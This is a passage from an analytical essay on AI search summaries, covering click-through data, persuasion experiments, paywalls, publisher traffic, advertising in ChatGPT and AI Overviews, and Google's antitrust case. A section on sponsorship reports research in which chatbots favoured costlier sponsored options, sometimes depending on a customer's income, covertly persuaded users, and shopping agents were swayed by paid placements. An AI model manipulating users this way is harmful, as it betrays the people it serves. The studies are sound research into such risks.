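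The Pew study has smaller problems too. Pew repeated the searches weeks later, so some people may have seen a summary that Pew didn't, or the reverse. It also collected at most three links from each summary, so it may have missed a few clicks on the others.

The 1% figure is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of search. Almost nobody went straight from a summary to one of its sources, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three. The 2026 audit of AI Overviews found that roughly one claim in nine lacked support, but few readers would discover an error by following the citations.

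A click is only a rough measure of checking. People open pages for other reasons, such as shopping, and they can check an answer without clicking a result by running another search. Pew recorded only the next step after each results page, so its figures do not measure how many people went on to compare two sources.

### Do summaries change what people believe?

An experiment can avoid the problem of different questions, because the researchers decide who sees what. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. Participants then reported their attitude to the issue, how likely they were to act on it and whether they supported related policies.

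The table shows the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A minus sign means people became less favourable. "n.s." marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Harm summary at top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 | −0.11 (n.s.) |
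| Support for policies | +0.04 (n.s.) | −0.23 | −0.07 (n.s.) |

The effects on attitudes are small, but large enough to matter when so many people see the summaries. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.25 means that about 60% of the people who saw a benefit summary were more favourable than the typical person who saw none, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

People's intentions and policy views changed less. Xu, Dash and colleagues found that the two kinds of summary, taken together, affected all three outcomes. But compared with no summary, only the harm summaries clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The researchers found no reliable difference in persuasive power between the two kinds, so the table is weak evidence that warnings work better than praise.

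These were debated issues, and a person who learns of a new harm has some reason to become more cautious, so changing one's mind after reading about it is not blind trust. But the same summary changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, which is harder to defend as good judgement. Part of the reason may be that more people read the top. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support, or on attitudes when benefit summaries were considered alone.

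Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes of people who trusted AI more and of those who knew less about the issue. For harm summaries, neither trust nor familiarity made a clear difference to attitudes. This partly supports the 2023 worry, since some of the people most open to persuasion were also the least equipped to notice a mistake.

The experiment measured reactions to mock pages in a single session. Xu, Dash and colleagues described it as a baseline for studies in more interactive and realistic settings. It tested whether summaries persuade people, but did not establish how often people would believe a false one.

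### How much did people compare before AI?

The warning about complacency assumes that people used to check. Pew's figures suggest that many did not, at least by opening results. Even without a summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits. About two-thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, ended with the person staying on Google or leaving it without opening a result. Many of those searches needed no checking, but it was already uncommon for someone to open both the food agency and the recipe site.

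People also relied on others for answers before AI. Sanderson and colleagues recount that librarians in the 1950s answered businesses' questions by phone and replied to letters, and that in the 1990s the commercial databases were so complex that only trained specialists could search them. Most people have chosen among search results for themselves only since the web arrived. The comparison between librarians and AI is limited, though, because a librarian can ask what the person needs the information for. Bender also answered the objection that "people can be wrong too" by saying that people are accountable for what they say.

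Summaries can also help readers. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered and learned more from summarised texts than from full ones, and were better at applying the knowledge to related subjects. Someone with little time or weak reading skills may therefore learn more about a subject from a sound summary than from three long pages she would never finish. She would still learn little about who wrote those pages, so this research doesn't contradict Shah and Bender, who are concerned with readers' knowledge of sources.

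In Pew's data, government websites also made up a larger share of the sources in Google's summaries (6%) than in standard results (2%). Using these sources helps the few people who click through, and it may improve the summaries that everyone else reads.

To find out whether people are losing the skill itself, researchers would have to test how well people judge unfamiliar pages without AI, then retest them years later. They would also need to compare heavy and light users of generated answers who started at the same level. Pew's records cover one month and the experiment on attitudes covers one sitting, so neither can answer the question. The loss of practice is a more serious concern for children who start with Gemini than for most readers of the 2023 article, because those children may never acquire the habit of doubting. Adults who learned to compare sources before 2023 may keep that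 habit even if they use it less.

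## Who controls and pays for access to information?

Knowing how to judge a source is of little use to someone who can't afford to read it. Sanderson and colleagues ended their 2023 article with this problem, and much of the history before it concerns who paid for searching.

In the 1950s, the public library controlled and paid for access to information. Parents went there for health information, tourists for travel tips and businesses for marketing advice. A librarian might take hours, days or even weeks to answer a question, but the service was free to the person asking.

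Computers made searching faster and, for a time, expensive. Dialog, a retrieval system that came out of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin in the 1960s, sold access to large collections of databases. FT PROFILE, a service of the *Financial Times*, offered five years of articles from every British broadsheet newspaper. In the 1990s it cost £1.60 a minute, an estimated £4.65 in 2023 money, so a 20-minute session cost the equivalent of £93. Users had to remember typed commands, and the results came in date order, so beginners took longer and paid more.

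Searching the web was free on Google from 1998, as it had been on earlier competitors such as AltaVista, but reading the results was not always free. As the authors point out, many articles and books still cost money, and libraries struggle with the price of the material they lend for free. They thought AI could "revolutionise search" and still "fail to revolutionise access", because a better search tool may find a paywalled article sooner without making it any cheaper.

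### What the authors claimed about access

This three-sentence conclusion states that content is moving behind fees and paid subscriptions as the AI industry grows, but it cites no figures and doesn't explain how that growth causes the shift. It only implies that people will have to pay for AI search itself, since the sentence is about content.

The idea that commercial aims will shape the answers goes further still, because the authors refer to "tensions between public access and increasingly powerful commercial entities" but never mention advertising or suggest how a company might change an answer. Sanderson and colleagues disclosed that Google Australia had helped fund the research centre that Thomas directs.

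### Paying for better answers

Basic generative search is free through AI Overviews, AI Mode and the free version of ChatGPT. Bonifield reports in *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go Plan Users* that the Go plan costs $8 a month and Plus, the cheapest plan without ads, costs $20. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

Stronger models cost more, and so do agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent in ChatGPT can browse the web, summarise what it finds and draft emails, according to IMD's *In Google vs LLM battle for search dominance, the consumer will win* (2025). People who pay OpenAI $20 a month can also use its personal agents, called Dots, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

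This is cheap by historical standards. At the authors' 2023 prices, $20 would have bought three to four minutes on FT PROFILE. Using a free service probably makes little difference to someone who wants to know how long cooked rice keeps. It may matter more to someone comparing insurance policies, because an agent can open and compare many pages that a short answer leaves out. The implied claim that users will pay is therefore true of the most capable tools but not, so far, of ordinary questions.

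### Lost visits and closed doors

Many free websites depend on a bargain with search engines. A publisher lets Google copy its pages, Google sends it readers, and advertisers pay to reach those readers. A recipe site earns nothing from a person who reads its advice about rice in Google's summary instead of visiting the site. Pew's finding that people click less when they see a summary suggests that this happens often, even if summaries don't explain the whole difference.

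Figures on the readership of Australian news sites conflict. ABC News' *How Google's AI Overviews are affecting Australian news websites* (2025) cites estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company, obtained a year after the summaries reached Australia. The combined readership of the top news sites was much lower than a year earlier. Most Australian news sites were getting fewer visits from search, and one had lost 35%. But Ipsos iris, the industry's standard measure, showed the combined readership of the top ten sites rising.

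Ipsos tracks thousands of devices and scales up the results, while Similarweb combines data from internet providers, browser plug-ins and apps. They can't both be right about total readership. But a site can lose visitors from search and gain readers from other sources, so the Ipsos figures don't rule out a fall in referral traffic.

The losses also depend on what a site publishes. Scott Purcell, a director of the Australian men's lifestyle site Man of Many, told ABC News that traffic to its informational articles had fallen by 10–30%. How-to guides, recipes and answers to common questions are the easiest pages to reduce to a paragraph, and Kevin Indig, an American search consultant, concluded from Similarweb's global data that they had suffered most and that news reporting was "fine".

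Google denies that clicks from its search results to websites have fallen sharply. It pointed the ABC to an August 2025 blog post in which it called the total number of clicks "relatively stable", without publishing the data. It also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality because visitors stay longer.

Google and the publishers could both be right. If people made 25% more searches and clicked 20% less often per search, total clicks would not change, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. Clicks could also shift from news sites to forums and video platforms without changing the total. Only Google has the records needed to check whether this is happening.

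Some of the largest estimates come from organisations with a stake in the dispute. In *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro (2025) reports that publishers' trade associations claim losses of up to 25% and a digital marketing company claims up to 50%. Both figures are worst cases, so neither is a good guide to what a typical publisher has lost.

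Some publishers now block AI companies' crawlers. According to Negreiro, Cloudflare, whose network many websites use, is supporting a group of publishers that plan to block crawlers collecting training material unless the companies pay. Blocking Google is harder. Publishers' representatives complained in 2025 that publishers could not opt out of AI Overviews without also losing their place in Google's regular search results. A site that gets most of its visitors from Google would then lose most of its remaining traffic by opting out.

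Other publishers sell licences to AI companies. The *Financial Times*, which once charged for FT PROFILE by the minute, agreed with OpenAI in April 2024 to let ChatGPT show attributed summaries of its journalism. News Corp, which owns many of Australia's newspapers, made a deal with OpenAI a month later. Small publishers have less to bargain with. Indig thought Google might eventually need only "a few licensing partnerships" and no other news sites.

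This evidence doesn't prove that readers are losing free access. A site that blocks a crawler can stay free to visitors, and a licence may bring paid journalism to people who use ChatGPT for free. To test the authors' claim directly, researchers would have to count the formerly free pages that now require payment. Falling traffic gives publishers a motive to charge, but a paywall is only a partial remedy because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an overview that makes a click unnecessary hurts sites funded by subscriptions as well as those funded by ads.

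### How advertising entered the answers

Advertising has paid for free search since long before chatbots. Google began selling text ads beside its results in 2000. Two years earlier, in the paper that introduced Google, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had warned that advertising would bias search engines towards advertisers.

Traditional search puts ads in labelled slots, and readers can scroll past them to the ranked list. In generative search, the model that writes the answer could also promote a product, so ad labels may no longer disclose all the paid influence on the page.

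Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). For shopping queries, the summary itself can include product suggestions labeled "sponsored", as IMD describes.

Ads are rare on other searches. Xu and colleagues found search ads on 2.16% of the results pages with an overview in their sample, and none inside the overview itself. The sample was mostly informational and trending queries, so people who are shopping will see more ads.

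ChatGPT's ads began in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules:

- Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans see ads.
- OpenAI chooses an ad by matching it with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her earlier reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see a meal kit.
- Each ad has a "sponsored" label and stands apart from the answer.
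- Ads may not appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.
- Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, but can't see conversations.

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. ChatGPT had ads in Australia by September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. A month later, ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

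OpenAI argues that ads help to pay for the free version. This is a serious point in favour of ads, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and many of them could not or would not pay $20 a month.

Its competitors have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' published policies. Microsoft also puts ads below Copilot's answer, but it selects them using the whole conversation and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains why they are relevant. Anthropic promises that Claude will have no ads and no unsolicited paid product mentions.

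### Could sponsorship change an answer?

OpenAI says ads do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Outsiders can't easily check this because they can't see the company's instructions to the model or its logs. Researchers have instead tested how models respond when asked to favour a sponsor.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers with well-paid occupations (64%) than to poorer customers (49%).

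Maier and colleagues repeated the test on twelve models, two of them from the original study, and got broadly similar results. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. This is encouraging for teaching information literacy, but asking for a table helps only people who already suspect that the advice may be biased.

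The exact rates warrant some caution. In an early run, Maier and colleagues measured only 4.7% because the model grading the answers reached its word limit before producing a grade.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people choose, whereas the tests above measured what models recommend. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, in which they had secretly made one title in five "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine and others talked to one of five recent chatbots.

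| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

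To get the detection score, the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted is averaged across everyone, and anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

When the descriptions were neutral, switching from search to a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. The gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Asking the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled the rate. Labels and a warning lowered it by less than six percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their choice for a dollar. Most of those who had already kept their book still kept it.

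Today's ads in ChatGPT most resemble the neutral chatbot, so they probably change few decisions as long as OpenAI keeps its promise. If a company let its model write the sales pitch, a "sponsored" label would offer little protection. These experiments were all simulations, and none tested the ads people see in ChatGPT or AI Overviews.

Advertising may still influence what an AI agent buys for a user who pays for an ad-free plan, because the agent encounters other companies' ads while shopping. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a low setting bought the best product every time when there was no promotion, but only 63.3% of the time when there were sponsored placements. In a separate comparison, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60.

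### Google's revenue and the courts

The ABC's 2025 report quoted Lily Ray, an American search consultant, who found it hard to imagine that Google could stay as profitable while giving people quick answers. A year later, its search revenue is still growing, by 12% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with 14.5% a year earlier. On a yearly basis, Google's search revenue is about 250 times the advertising revenue that OpenAI announced in August.

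Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that people clicked on 8% more ads and that each click cost advertisers 4% more. Together these account for the growth, since 1.08 × 1.04 is about 1.12. Clicks grew 11% over the first nine months as a whole, so their growth is slowing. Google also showed 14% fewer ads on partner sites, where it shares revenue with other publishers.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a 24% fall in net income, which Xinhua attributes mostly to losses on investments. Its operating income rose 30%.

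Google also maintains its position through contracts. It reportedly paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to remain Safari's default search engine, according to IMD. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through such deals. The US Justice Department wanted him to order Google to sell its Chrome browser.

Mehta refused in his remedies ruling of 2 September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini chatbot, but let Google keep paying for default placement. He also ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with competitors. AI chatbots influenced his decision because he thought their makers could compete with Google in a way that earlier search companies had not. In December 2025 he limited default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026,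 and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

Sharing data could help a competitor build a better search engine, which would reduce Google's control over how people find information, but it would not make newspaper subscriptions cheaper. The remedies also don't let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews while staying in Google's ranked list.
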